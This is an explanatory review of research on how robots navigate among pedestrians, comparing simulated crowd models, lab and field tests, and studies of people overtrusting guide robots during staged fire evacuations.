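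Now the robot meets someone who is looking at a phone and does nothing to avoid it. The robot starts to move aside at two metres as usual, but they touch about 0.8 seconds later, when it has moved less than half the distance it needs. It would have had to start at four metres to avoid the person on its own. Braking late wouldn't help much either, because the person would walk into it.

A robot that itself steers by ORCA has some protection against a person who fails to move, because it constantly recalculates and takes on half of the remaining distance each time. Its planned sidestep grows from 30 centimetres to 45, then 52.5, and so on, but this works only if the robot started early enough.

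### Training in one crowd and testing in another

Researchers can prevent this by hiding the robot from the simulated pedestrians during training, so that it has to do all the avoiding. Van Der Meer and colleagues did so in their comparison of pedestrian models, published in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in January 2026. They trained robots using every combination of three learning methods, three pedestrian models (ORCA, the social force model and the headed variant) and three sets of training scenarios, which produced 27 controllers. They then tested each controller with all three pedestrian models, in crowds of 5 to 25, for a total of 81,000 runs.

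For the best of the three learning methods, the pedestrian model used in training affected the robot's behaviour more than the one used in testing. Robots trained among ORCA pedestrians spent more time within 50 centimetres of people and changed speed more sharply, especially in dense crowds. Robots trained with the social force model were the most cautious, while those trained with its headed variant were faster and took shorter paths.

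ORCA's cooperative pedestrians can't have taught the robot to expect people to make way, because it was invisible to them during training. But each robot began by imitating 3,000 runs in which a robot moved by the same rule as the pedestrians around it, so the ORCA-trained robots may have learned to pass close to people from runs that followed ORCA.

In the tests, however, the pedestrians could see the robot and avoid it. The best learning method reached its goal in nearly every run, whichever rule the pedestrians followed. Simpler planners, including one that drove straight ahead and ignored everyone, did best among ORCA pedestrians and worst among those following the social force model. A developer who tested only with ORCA would therefore have underestimated how much the training helped. Van Der Meer and colleagues warn that tests with ORCA may not be fully informative, probably because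 real crowds are less cooperative.

Hiding the robot from simulated pedestrians is unrealistic, since most people do react to one, but unrealistic partners can still be useful for training. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) compared models of human behaviour in simulations of motorway driving and of handing over objects. The models that most resembled recorded human behaviour did not consistently produce the best robots. Robots sometimes performed better when the simulated people behaved differently in training than in the test. The study did not cover walking crowds, but it suggests that researchers should choose pedestrians for training and for testing separately, because a test has to represent the people the robot will meet.

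### PopNavShift: the same encounters with different people

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PopNavShift*, kept the robots and encounters the same and changed the pedestrians. They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google language model, 600 invented personal profiles from a public collection and asked it what each person would do in eight encounters with a robot. A fixed formula converted the model's answers for each profile into settings for a simulated pedestrian.

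| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Reaction delay | 0.15 to 1.2 seconds |
| Clearance kept from the robot | 0.3 to 1.2 metres |
| Readiness to yield | 0 to 1 |
| Avoidance strength | 0.6 to 2.2 |
| Preferred walking speed | 0.6 to 1.8 metres per second |
| Distance at which the person starts to go round | 1 to 4 metres |
| Willingness to use small gaps | 0 to 1 |

Encounters vary widely within these ranges. If a person walking at 1.3 metres per second and a robot moving at 1.0 metres per second approach each other head-on, the gap shrinks by 35 centimetres during the shortest reaction delay and by 2.8 metres during the longest.

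Tan and colleagues built eight overlapping populations from these pedestrians. One consisted of identical average pedestrians, and another drew on all 600 profiles. Four others contained, respectively, people in a hurry, people who needed support with mobility, cautious people, and people who distrusted robots. The last two used the same 202 profiles, one with moderate or no time pressure and the other with a deadline.

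The researchers tested three planners. The reactive one looked two seconds ahead and changed course only when a conflict was imminent. The early-yielding one looked 4.5 seconds ahead, pulled over to a clear spot and waited. The third followed ORCA. They ran each planner through 312 encounters with every population, on pavements and at crossings, bottlenecks and obstructions, for a total of 7,488 runs. They also simulated every encounter without a robot to measure how much the robot delayed people.

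| | Reactive | Early-yielding | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached its goal | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Collided with a pedestrian | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Collided with the surroundings | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Ran out of time | 7.0% | 13.0% | 3.1% |
| Average delay to pedestrians | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Average delay to the worst-affected tenth | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

Which planner is best depends on the measure. ORCA delayed people least but ran into the surroundings in about one run in 14. The early-yielding planner came closest to the legal rule that robots give way, but it failed most often and had the most collisions with pedestrians. The results don't distinguish between a robot hitting a person and a person walking into a waiting robot, so the early-yielding planner's main problem may have been that it stood in people's way.

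Tan and colleagues report success and collision rates only as averages over all eight populations, so it is unclear how much they varied between populations. They do report how often changing the population reversed the ranking of two planners in the same physical situation. Giving the 202 people in the matched populations a deadline reversed the ranking by the robot's travel time in 8.6 per cent of comparisons, and the ranking by average delay to pedestrians in 22.4 per cent. The figures across all pairs of populations were similar, at 8.7 and 25.8 per cent. The deadline shortened people's delays with the reactive and ORCA planners but lengthened them with the early-yielding planner.

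The researchers then repeated part of the test with a second model of pedestrian movement. Pedestrians in the main runs moved according to ORCA, while those in the second model, called Human-like, respond to visual signs of an approaching collision. The comparison covered four of the populations and 12 encounters without obstacles, and included only situations that every planner completed.

| Ranking by | Reversals with ORCA pedestrians | Reversals with Human-like pedestrians |
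|---|---|---|
| Robot's travel time | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Average delay to pedestrians | 10.5% | 35.2% |
| Delay to the worst-affected tenth | 9.8% | 34.6% |

Under both models, changing the population affected the planners' ranking by pedestrian delay more than their ranking by robot travel time. But reversals in the delay ranking were more than three times as common with the Human-like model as with the other. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some rankings also changed between the two models, but they don't say which planner did best among Human-like pedestrians. That result would be useful because the ORCA planner may have had an advantage in the main test, where the pedestrians also followed ORCA.

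A reversal can also be tiny. The researchers treated only differences of up to 0.02 seconds as ties, so it counts as a reversal if one planner delays people by 0.03 seconds less than another in one population and by 0.03 seconds more in the next. The robots' travel times differed more. The early-yielding planner was on average 5.5 seconds slower than the reactive one, so their order was harder to reverse. This may explain part of the contrast between the two rankings.

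Nobody has checked the simulated pedestrians against real ones. When the researchers tried a simpler formula for converting answers into movement, reversals by average delay rose from 24.5 to 37.5 per cent in a smaller set of encounters. The simulation represented people who needed mobility support as discs with a lower top speed, with no extra space for a wheelchair or walking frame. Tan and colleagues say their populations don't represent any real city or group, but they show that a ranking from one simulated crowd may not hold for another, particularly if it is based on inconvenience to people.

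### How six people avoided a small robot

Even a well-tested model of how people avoid each other may be wrong about how they avoid robots. For *A Study in Zucker* (Day and Karamouzas, 2024), six graduate students walked across a university lobby, with or without a robot present. The robot was 42 centimetres tall and moved at up to 0.5 metres per second. Motion trackers on the students' caps recorded 309 walks.

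Day and Karamouzas measured how strongly people avoided imminent collisions. They counted how often a person and the robot were on course to collide within a given time, then divided this by how often it would happen if the two ignored each other. They converted this ratio, g, into an "interaction energy", E, proportional to log(1/g), which is 2.3 if such situations occur a tenth as often as they would by chance and infinite if they never occur.

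In earlier footage of crowds, the energy between two people rose without limit once they were less than about 0.3 seconds from a collision, but between a person and the robot it levelled off. The students allowed near-collisions with the robot that people in the footage would have avoided with each other, although nobody touched it. Day and Karamouzas had expected people to be more cautious around the robot, but in hindsight they think a slow, knee-high machine isn't intimidating.

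A simulator that treats such a robot as another pedestrian may therefore make simulated people avoid it too strongly. Day and Karamouzas suggest a model that combines distance with time to collision. They don't expect the finding to apply to humanoids or fast transport robots, which people might avoid more than they avoid each other. The comparison is also between six students in a lobby and crowds in a different place, so something other than the robot may explain some of the difference.

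The students encountered three controllers. Two predicted and avoided collisions, and one of these used a version of a learning method that Van Der Meer and colleagues also tested. The third drove in a straight line at constant speed. The students' speed, travel time, path and safety showed no statistically significant difference between the three. But in the simulations by Van Der Meer and colleagues, the learned controllers were clearly better than a robot that ignored everyone.

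Six people are too few to rule out a real difference between the controllers, but Day and Karamouzas offer a plausible reason for the result. People could see that the straight-moving robot wasn't going to react, so they adjusted early, whereas a robot that tried to share the avoiding left them unsure what it would do. The simulated pedestrians didn't have this problem because their rules don't include working out what kind of robot they are facing.

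### What counts as a collision, and as yielding

Scores also depend on what the researchers count. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for robots with a laser scanner at ankle height. Such a scanner detects two moving legs rather than a whole person, and it misses the shoes, which stick out below the beam. Most simulators represent people as discs, so the researchers gave their simulated people legs and feet.

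The simulated pedestrians could not see the robot during training but could react to it in tests. This is a sensible way to train, but a low collision rate in the tests is then partly due to pedestrians avoiding the robot. A second test with the robot hidden would have shown how much their reactions lowered the rate.

Vaglio and colleagues also divided collisions with people into active and passive ones. A collision is active if the robot is moving faster than 0.1 metres per second and the person is within 1.5 metres and inside a 90-degree sector in front of it. All others are passive. A collision is therefore passive if someone walks into a stopped robot, but also if a moving robot clips somebody beside it. The robot in this simulator could not reverse, but if one that could backed into someone, as in Tempe, that would count as passive too.

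The distinction between active and passive collisions affects what the robot learns, because the penalties differ. The robot lost 50 points for an active collision, 9 for running out of time and only 3.5 for a passive collision, so it was penalised more for running out of time than for having somebody walk into it. Passive collisions were rare in the tests, at 0.9 per cent of runs for the best controller, but the pedestrians could see the robot and avoid it.

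The yielding score covers only the moments when at least one person is in the zone in front of the robot. It is the percentage of those moments in which the robot is moving at no more than 0.1 metres per second. If someone is in the zone for four seconds and the robot stops for two of them before driving on, it scores 50 per cent. A robot that freezes in a crowd and never moves again scores 100 per cent.

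| Controller | Reached its goal | Ran out of time | Yielding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window approach, a standard planner | 77.7% | 20.1% | 64.5% |
| TAGD, an earlier learned controller | 88.2% | 3.1% | 63.0% |
| New controller, trained with legs | 95.1% | 0.7% | 32.4% |
| New controller, trained with discs | 73.1% | 0.0% | 2.9% |

Vaglio and colleagues point out that the standard planner probably earned part of its high score by freezing. Freezing explains TAGD's score less well, because TAGD seldom ran out of time, though it took longer than the new controller to reach its goal. The score also gives no credit to a robot that steers round people early enough to keep them out of the zone. A robot that moves aside gets no credit until it has almost stopped, although Zhou's participants preferred a robot that moved aside on narrow paths.

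The last two rows show how much the shape of the simulated people can matter. The controller trained with discs had an active collision, or hit an obstacle, in 24.5 per cent of runs, compared with 3.3 per cent for the one trained with legs. But both faced pedestrians with legs in the test, which put the disc-trained controller at a disadvantage. The comparison also doesn't test whether the simulated legs are close enough to real ones. The researchers put the better controller on a small real robot among five or six people indoors and report that it succeeded "in several experiments", but they give no numbers.

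### The claim of direct transfer in NavIsaacLab

In *NavIsaacLab*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) say that their real-world experiments "confirm" that a controller trained in their simulator can work on a real robot without further training. The simulator has photorealistic scenes and pedestrians with 24 moving joints, whose movements are based on recordings of real people.

In eight scenes with 3 to 15 people, the simulated pedestrians reached their destinations in 88.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 74.2 per cent when the social force model chose their paths. The rate of collisions with other agents was 7.8 per cent, down from 17.2 per cent with the social force model. The pedestrians' poses were also more varied and closer to the recordings than those of the simulator's standard animated people. These improvements don't establish that the pedestrians respond to a robot as people would,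 because a pedestrian can move realistically and still step aside at the wrong moment.

There is much less evidence from the real robot. Xia and colleagues drove a small wheeled robot in a school corridor and a crowded lobby. In the corridor, it moved slightly to the left to make room for someone coming the other way. In the lobby, it found a way out between two approaching people and an obstacle. The researchers provide maps, photographs and a video.

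The researchers don't report how many runs they made, how many people the robot met, or whether those people knew about the test. They also don't give a success rate or a collision rate, or say how often anyone had to intervene or what the people thought. They didn't run another controller in the same places, so we can't tell whether the simulator's realism helped. A robot trained among simple discs might have managed both encounters too.

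If the two described tests were the only runs and both succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 78 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 runs without a failure. Xia and colleagues have therefore shown that direct transfer is possible, but not that it is reliable. The field test of SICNav in Munich looked less impressive because people often had to take control, but a prospective user can learn far more from its count of takeovers over a known distance.

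### What each kind of study can support

Simulation is a very good way to find failures. The simulator with legs can compute up to 135,000 time steps of 0.15 seconds each second, or more than five and a half hours of simulated walking. At that rate, researchers can test a robot thousands of times with a child darting out from behind a parked car, which nobody could ethically arrange on a street. Any failure still needs checking, because an error in the simulator may have caused it. Simulation can also compare designs fairly under stated assumptions, since every design can face exactly the same encounters.

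Simulation can't provide an injury rate by itself, because that requires knowing how often conflicts occur, how often people fail to avoid them, and how badly collisions injure people. The reactive planner in *PopNavShift* collided with a pedestrian in 2.6 per cent of runs. At that rate, the 427 conflicts in Amsterdam would have produced about 11 collisions, but none were reported, even with a robot that did less to avoid people. Because the two settings differ in many ways, a rate from one can't stand in for a rate from the other.

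Software agents also can't show whether people would trust a robot or feel comfortable near it. Researchers can study trust with real people in virtual buildings, though the participants know the robot can't hurt them. The table uses the four kinds of evidence introduced at the start.

| Conclusion | Fully simulated test | Human-in-the-loop test | Laboratory experiment | Field observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
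| The robot fails in a certain situation | Yes, unless the simulator is at fault | Yes, with the same caution | Yes | Yes, if the situation arises |
| One design is better than another | Under the stated assumptions | For people using a screen or headset | For the participants and the staged task | If both face similar conditions |
| The robot copes with rare dangers | As far as the model is right | Partly, since nobody is at risk | Seldom, because of the risk | Only after very long observation |
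| People respond as the model predicts | No | Partly | Yes, in that setting | Yes, at that site |
| People feel comfortable | No | Weak evidence | Yes, for the participants | Yes, if researchers ask them |
| People's trust matches the robot's reliability | No | Partly, without physical danger | Yes, if reliability is known | Only if reliability is known |
| Injuries per kilometre | No | No | No | Yes, with complete counts and enough distance |

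## Following a robot during a fire alarm: trust beyond competence

In an emergency, people tend to leave a building by the door they came in through, even when another exit is closer. Crowding at that door can be deadly. Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, gives the example of the Station nightclub fire of 2003, which killed 100 people. A robot that directed people to a clear exit could save lives. In a corridor or at a doorway, people only have to judge what a robot will do next, but in a fire they also have to judge whether it knows the way out.

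### The staged fire at Georgia Tech

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, staged an emergency with a guide robot, artificial smoke and a fire alarm. According to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016), the robot was a customised Pioneer P3-AT, a wheeled research machine. It had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it.

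The participants, most of them college students, knew nothing about the emergency. They expected to follow the robot to a conference room and read an article there. The robot took an efficient route for 13 people and a roundabout one for another 13. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the roundabout route as going into the wrong room and driving round in a circle twice.

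Once each person was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with smoke, which set off the alarm. When the person opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red, with white arms that pointed towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the door they had used to enter the building.

All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those 13 to ignore it. Engadget reports that 30 people started the experiment. Two never left the room, and the researchers removed two others. If the two who stayed count as not following, 26 out of 28 followed the robot.

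The researchers then tried more obvious failures with 16 other people. Ten of them saw a robot that appeared broken or unable to move, and an experimenter told some of them that it had broken down. The robot pointed the other six to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Some of the six still followed it there, and most did not leave the way they had come in. Across all the conditions, about 40 of the 42 people (95 per cent) either followed the robot or stood beside it.

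### Trusting too much and too little

*Trust in Automation* (2004), by the psychologists Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) summarises it as a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, rather than exceeding it (overtrust) or falling short of it (undertrust).

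Wagner illustrates the risk with a trust fall, in which one person leans back and relies on another to catch them. Leaning back earns 12 points if the partner catches them and 0 if not, while standing still always earns 6. If the partner catches them with probability p, leaning back earns 12p points on average, so it is the better choice when p is above 0.5. Leaning back when p is 0.3 earns 3.6 points on average instead of 6, and standing still when p is 0.9 earns 6 instead of an average of 10.8.

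People can also overtrust a partner because they underestimate the harm. If a fall would hurt enough to count as −12, leaning back is worthwhile only when p is above 0.75. Someone who overlooks the possible injury will lean back when p is 0.6, even if they know exactly how reliable the partner is.

Overtrust and undertrust lead to different accidents. Someone who overtrusts a delivery robot may step out half a metre in front of it, but at 5 mph even a robot that brakes as well as the factory arm needs about a metre to stop. Someone who undertrusts it may swerve into the road and be hit by a car, which a count of collisions with robots would not include.

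In an evacuation, a person who undertrusts a guide robot may ignore good directions and join the crush at the main door. Overtrust is harder to identify. In the main Georgia Tech experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit, away from the smoke, so following it was not obviously a mistake. But the robot's earlier errors made no visible difference to what people did. The test with the blocked room is clearer evidence of overtrust, but it had only six participants.

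### What people said and what they did

In earlier virtual experiments, the same group had found that one error greatly reduced trust. Robinette, Howard and Wagner recruited people online to find their way out of a maze-like office, which they navigated in first person with the arrow keys. Each person did two rounds in different mazes and chose before each round whether to have a robot guide. Some robots led straight to the exit, while others wandered before finding it or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

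In one version, participants earned a dollar in each round for getting out within 30 seconds, and less after that, down to nothing at 90 seconds. In the other, the researchers asked them to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would survive only if they got out in time. The table covers the 90 people in each version who chose the robot in the first round and whose results the researchers compared.

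| | Used the robot again after good guidance | Used it again after bad guidance | Reported trust after good guidance | Reported trust after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Simulated emergency | 29 of 30 (97%) | About half of 60 | 27 of 30 (90%) | Just over a third of 60 |

With money at stake, bad guidance halved the share of people who reported trusting the robot, but most people who received it still used the robot again. Of the 42 who did, 20 did not say they trusted it, and 12 of those 20 said they used it out of curiosity. Measuring only use would therefore have overestimated trust, and relying only on the questionnaire would have led a researcher to expect many more people to abandon the robot. In the simulated emergency, people's answers matched their choices more closely, though some still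 followed the failed robot out of curiosity.

The mismatch can also occur in person. Wagner cites a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it into a locked dormitory. Fifteen people said afterwards that they had thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. They were hardly expressing confidence in the robot, so they may have acted more out of politeness or because they did not take their own suspicion seriously.

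### Why the screen and the building gave different results

About half the people in the virtual emergency abandoned the robot after it failed, but nobody did in the main Georgia Tech experiment. The small sample can't easily explain the difference. If people in the building had been as likely to abandon the robot as those online, the probability of all 13 following it would have been less than 1 in 5,000.

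One possible reason is that people at home are not frightened. Stress may leave someone in a smoky hallway less able to weigh what the robot did earlier, while a person at a keyboard can think it over. Robinette, Howard and Wagner accept that pretending to be in an emergency is unlikely to produce the same adrenaline as a real one. But they also say it is hard to know which setting is closer to a real fire, since nobody in the building was in danger either.

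The two experiments also differed in ways unrelated to whether the robot was on a screen. Online, participants had to decide explicitly whether to use the robot, after reading that people with a bad guide typically did not survive. In the hallway, the robot was already pointing, and nobody asked participants to choose. The virtual robot had also failed at the same task it was about to repeat, and participants had lost the bonus or their virtual life as a result. The real robot had only taken a poor route to a meeting room, which everyone eventually reached.

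Some evidence suggests that these differences matter more than the use of a virtual building. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a virtual reality copy of an earlier physical evacuation, with the same procedure in a matching building. The exits people chose, the time they took to leave and their trust in the robot were much the same in virtual reality as in the real building. The procedure described doesn't include a mistake by the robot before the alarm, so the results don't show whether virtual reality also reproduces trust after an error.

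In a doctoral thesis on fire evacuations without robots, Arias found that people in virtual reality often acted as others had in physical events. But they did not always treat a realistic-looking virtual fire as a threat, so researchers have to give them a reason to take it seriously.

Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that simulated evacuations need support from experiments with real robots, because a wrong conclusion could endanger evacuees. This seems right, particularly for trust after a robot makes an error, because his group's virtual results would have led designers to expect far more caution than people showed in the building.

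### Trust or obedience?

The Georgia Tech participants may have followed the robot without trusting it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations the researchers raised. Participants may have known they were safe, followed out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. They were also young and perhaps unusually trusting of technology.

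Several details support these doubts. The researchers had asked participants to follow the robot to the conference room and told them the study was testing how well it could guide people, so continuing to follow it was a natural way to cooperate. Wagner reports that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. He also reports that they said they trusted the robot, but they may have said so to justify having followed it.

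They also had few alternatives. Smoke filled the hallway they had come through, few of them noticed the exit sign, and the robot was the most conspicuous thing in view. Every condition that Wagner lists included the robot, so it is unclear how many people would have gone to the back exit without it. The small sample is a lesser weakness. Even if all 13 people follow a robot that has made mistakes, the true share who would do so could be as low as 79 per cent (the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence).

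In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023) designed a virtual reality experiment that deals with some of these objections. A robot first shows participants round a university building, then tells them that they can go anywhere and leave by any exit they see, and lets them explore for two minutes. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. It then gives bad advice and finally tries to lead them towards the gunman, past nearby exits that other people are using to escape. In a comparison condition, the robot announces the emergency and switches itself off, which shows what people do without its advice.

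Holbrook and colleagues say, without giving figures, that people took the attack seriously and behaved much as they had in physical experiments. The design makes it much harder to argue that people followed the robot because they misunderstood the rules. It can't rule out that they followed it out of politeness, or because they knew the bullets weren't real.

Later physical experiments confirm that people readily follow a guide robot. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off an unexpected smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 people. The robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28 per cent followed. That percentage matches 101 out of 106 people but no whole number out of 112, so it probably excludes a few participants.

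These results are less useful as evidence about robots that have made mistakes. In a similar experiment, described in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), the robot led each person to a cubicle, waited there for four minutes while they read, then turned and gestured towards the door when the alarm went off. It made no deliberate errors on the way. People who follow a robot that has worked well so far may be making a reasonable choice.

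Wagner worked on both the Georgia Tech study and the 2023 one, so the later result is not an independent replication. In his 2021 review, he mentions only one evacuation experiment with a physical robot from outside his own research, by Boukas and colleagues (2015). About 12 per cent of evacuees followed that robot. Wagner doesn't explain in the review why the figure was so much lower, but it is a reason not to treat 95 per cent as typical of all robots and buildings.

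Other people can also influence whether someone follows a robot, but the Georgia Tech participants met the robot alone. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated building in which animated figures went one way while the robot pointed another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) announced plans for physical trials in which the researchers' helpers would ignore the robot's directions.

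### Apologies, explanations and recognising failure

A robot that has lost someone's trust can regain it with a well-timed message. In virtual office evacuations, Wagner and his colleagues had a robot take people on a roundabout route and then apologise, promise to do better, or give a reason to follow it, such as "The other exit is blocked." In one comparison, trust was 23 per cent when the robot spoke right after its mistake and 70 per cent when it spoke as the person was choosing an exit.

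Such messages raise trust without necessarily making it better calibrated, because an apology doesn't improve the robot's ability to find exits. Suppose a robot points 100 people towards a blocked exit. If people followed the robot at the same rate as they reported trusting it, 70 of them would go the wrong way after a well-timed apology, instead of 23. Telling people that the other exit is blocked is more useful, but only if the robot's information is correct.

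When a robot fails to meet people's expectations in a high-stakes situation, trust may take time to recover even if the robot explains itself. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (Zhou, Hunt and Bode, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Webb and colleagues as evidence for this. Slow recovery may be appropriate if the robot still has the same fault, but it is a disadvantage if engineers have fixed the fault.

Calibrating trust also depends on whether people can tell that a robot has failed. In pilot tests for their virtual experiments, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others watched a robot drive repeatedly into a wall and did not realise anything was wrong. In the main emergency version, two people who had followed a wandering robot said they trusted it because it moved quickly.

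Those two comments suggest that smooth, confident movement could make matters worse if people mistake it for knowledge of the building. It is still unclear whether predictable behaviour improves calibration or only raises trust, and none of these experiments was designed to find out. A suitable test would need a reliable robot and an unreliable one, each moving predictably for some people and unpredictably for others. Predictability would help only if it made people better at telling the two robots apart, not if it just raised trust and led them to follow both more often.

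The experiments described so far give a rough baseline for such a test. In the virtual emergency, the share of people who used the robot again was 47 percentage points higher after good guidance than after bad. The difference was 13 points when money was at stake and zero in the main Georgia Tech experiment.

The 2016 paper concludes that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Perfect operation is unrealistic, and a robot can show only the faults it can detect. A robot with an out-of-date map may give wrong directions while passing every self-test. A research project listed by Pennsylvania State University, *CAREER: No Time to Explain*, aims to develop evacuation robots that help people decide when to trust them.

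### Robots that only have to get out of the way

Most robots in a burning building will be there to clean or deliver things, not to guide people out. Zhou, Hunt and Bode argue that legal liability and trust problems largely rule out giving robots authority over evacuees, and that robots should focus on staying out of their way. In May 2026 they reported a human-in-the-loop test of how several robots should do this. It had 56 participants, and the hotel, the fire alarm and the robots were simulated.

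Each participant left a hotel room and went down a corridor 30 metres long and 2.2 metres wide, where they met four robots. For half the participants, the corridor walls had niches just big enough for a robot. Everyone experienced all four robot strategies, in varying order, and then ranked them.

| Strategy | What the robots did | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Pulled over to the wall, or into a niche if there was one | 1.29 |
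| Line escape | Moved along the side of the corridor towards the exit | 2.25 |
| Freeze | Stopped where they were | 2.91 |
| Shortest path | Drove down the middle of the corridor to the exit | 3.55 |

Stopping came third, although robots that meet a crowd usually stop by default. In the Delft experiment on narrow paths, people also preferred a robot that moved aside. When the robots could pull into niches, people's closest distance to a robot averaged 1.66 metres, compared with 0.81 metres without niches, and people reported feeling calmer.

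Participants also felt more delayed by robots that drove along the side of the corridor when it had niches, although their recorded movements did not differ significantly. Zhou, Hunt and Bode suggest that people expected the robots to use the niches and were annoyed when they drove past. That is plausible, but they didn't measure expectations, and the effect was small and came from comparing two groups of 28 people.

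The ranking may not apply to a real evacuation with many people. Each participant was alone with the robots, and a row of robots parked along a wall could become a bottleneck in a crowd. Robots that drive towards the exit with everyone else might then work better, as some research on crowd flow suggests. All the participants were also between 18 and 34, and none risked tripping over a robot in the smoke.
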